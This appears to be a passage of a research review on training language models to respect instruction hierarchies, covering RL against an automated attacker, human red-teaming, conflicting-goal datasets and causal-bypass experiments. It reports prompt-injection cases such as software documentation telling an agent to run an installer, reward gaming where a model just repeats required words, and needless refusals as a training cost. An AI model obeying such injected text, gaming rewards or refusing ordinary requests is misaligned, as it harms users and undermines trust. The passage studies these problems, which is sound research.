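Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user instead asks for an answer in French, the model should answer in French and keep the PIN secret.

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. For each task, another model wrote a message that conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, tried it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it to make it more effective. A program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranking instruction. The researchers kept the tasks easy, such as including a particular word, so that failures would result from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

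Across 16 tests, the share of answers that respected the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of these tests were quite unlike the training. The share rose from 84% to 95% on conversations where people had tried to make the user's instructions conflict with the system message, and from 44% to 100% on an internal set of malicious instructions aimed at agents. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the models and let them refine their attacks. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the newly trained model, although they made more attempts against the newly trained one.

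Chen and colleagues looked for kinds of conflict that existing training data lacked. They divided each task into goals, such as summarizing a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. Training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

They therefore created 9,544 examples of conflicting goals. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. The model should put tags around the user's sentence without carrying out the request in it. The examples generally also include each pair with the two instructions swapped, so the model can't tell from an instruction's content whether to follow it and has to learn from its position.

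Their measure is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. A model that completes 80% of tasks without a conflict and 60% with one would score 75%. After training, this score rose by 34.3 points for a Qwen model and 19.4 points for a Gemma model, averaged over four benchmarks of more realistic tasks. In one task, a model had to analyze software whose documentation contained a command to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the newly trained version summarized the software and asked first.

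Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's training set raised scores by 18.0 and 10.5 points over using that part alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the new kind of conflict. But the combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. A fairer comparison would add the same number of examples of the old kinds of conflict.

### Training on interventions

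Training examples can also let a model succeed without using the instruction. Suppose 95% of the training prompts that ask for an answer in a particular language are already written in that language. A model that ignores the request and copies the language of the question will be right 95% of the time. If the developer instead chose the requested language at random from two, regardless of the question's language, copying would work only half the time.

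Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied the same problem in models that report on their own internal states. They trained models to state, for example, how active a particular neuron (a single number inside the network) had been when the model processed a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports on new text were accurate. But for many neurons, the reports no longer matched when the researchers set the value themselves. The model had been inferring the value from clues that normally accompany it, as someone might guess a barometer's reading by looking at the sky. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

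Their remedy was to intervene during training as well. They set the neuron to random values and trained the model to report those values, using the combined objective

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on values set by the researchers) + penalty for changing the model's other behavior

where w is a number between 0 and 1. This fixed most of the bypass. The reports also became more accurate on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, even when nobody had touched the neuron. That makes sense if the clues the model had relied on were specific to the kind of text it trained on.

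The experiment bears only indirectly on instructions, because it tested whether mostly small models could report single numbers inside themselves, not whether they did what somebody asked. It does show that a model can report a number accurately without the number causing the report, and that randomizing the number during training can create that causal connection. The pairs of reversed instructions that Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues used work on a similar principle. In the experiment, however, the new skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training. If training on instructions had the same limit, a developer would have to vary every kind of instruction she cared about.

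### What the gains leave out and what they cost

The strongest objection is that training may fix only the failures it targets. Pyatkin and colleagues raised their Tülu model's score on unfamiliar instructions to 45%, so it still failed more than half the time. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the model's compliance stayed at 86% when system and developer messages conflicted, although it improved on other kinds of conflict. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed copy of the improved model, and the attacker's success rate kept rising. Chen and colleagues didn't test their models against attacks designed specifically for those models.

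A reward that counts only compliance can increase compliance while making answers worse, just as one that counts only correct math can make a model worse at following instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues' training lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one of their examples, a user asks how a flower shop should price its pots and requires the answer to include certain words, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model just repeated the required words in bold.

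Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a reward model's judgment of the whole answer. An answer that followed at least some of its instructions got an extra point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, compared with 45% without the correction and 25% originally. This run may have been shorter than the one that reached 45%, so the correction could account for less than the full 15-point difference.

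Training on conflicts can also encourage needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything will never reveal a secret. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that merely looked forbidden. Leaving these out raised average compliance slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but reduced helpfulness in safety tests from 77% to 61%. Even with these requests included, GPT-5-Mini did worse on two other measures after training. The share of comparisons in which its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for how well its style suited users fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

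People who blame training can reply that each of these drawbacks reveals another gap in the reward or the examples, which developers could fill. The success of the harmless requests supports this. But they could attribute any failure to a fault that nobody has found yet, so their claim needs tests that it could fail.

### Telling the explanations apart

One test is to train models of the same design in different ways and see whether instructions affect them differently. Researchers have done this many times, including in the math experiments of Fu and colleagues. The most carefully controlled example is *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data for a late stage of training, then trained Olmo-3-7B separately on the edited and unedited versions, keeping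 everything else the same.

After the unedited training, the model solved 12% of math problems when told to "Think step by step" and 6% when told to "Think duck duck goose". After the edited training, it solved 15% and 17%, respectively. A phrase that describes no method of reasoning had become at least as effective as one that does. "Step by step" still worked although the edited training did not include it, presumably because the model had already learned it.

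In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues changed "okay" to "chicken" in the training data, because "Okay" often introduced worked reasoning. They then supplied "Chicken" as the first word of the model's answers to math problems. The model got 37% right, compared with 2% after training on the unedited data.

So training can determine whether a phrase has any effect and what that effect is. This is strong evidence that training sets the degree of control, but a difference between two imperfect models can't show that the best training would remove every failure. In the same study, the effect also depended heavily on context. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of a later paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

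Another test is whether targeted training removes a failure permanently. So far researchers have shown large reductions, and sometimes perfect scores on a fixed set of attacks, but they measured these soon after the training. Developers keep training their models, and the results of Fu and colleagues suggest that later training could undo the gains. To find out, one could take the GPT-5-Mini model trained on conflicts, train it further with a reward only for correct math, and repeat the tests.

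The clearest evidence against the training explanation would be a failure rate that every training method approaches and none gets below. Two methods tested by Pyatkin and colleagues seemed to reach such a floor on IFBench, but different training got past it. The researchers trained the same model on the same prompts with direct preference optimization and with reinforcement learning. The two versions scored 80% and 90% on IFEval, but only 29% and 31% on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions. With the researchers' full training recipe, the same starting model reached 45% on IFBench. Llama and Qwen models that they trained to reason before answering, starting from versions trained only to continue text, reached 54%.

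These experiments don't rule out a lower floor on the failure rate, and none of them properly tested for one. A proper test would use instructions that make clear what counts as success and set the temperature to zero, so that neither vague requests nor random sampling could cause the failures. It would then compare several training methods on new kinds of instruction while steadily increasing the amount and variety of the training data. If all the methods' failure rates leveled off at about the same point above zero, that would be good evidence that the unreliability comes from the causal relation itself.
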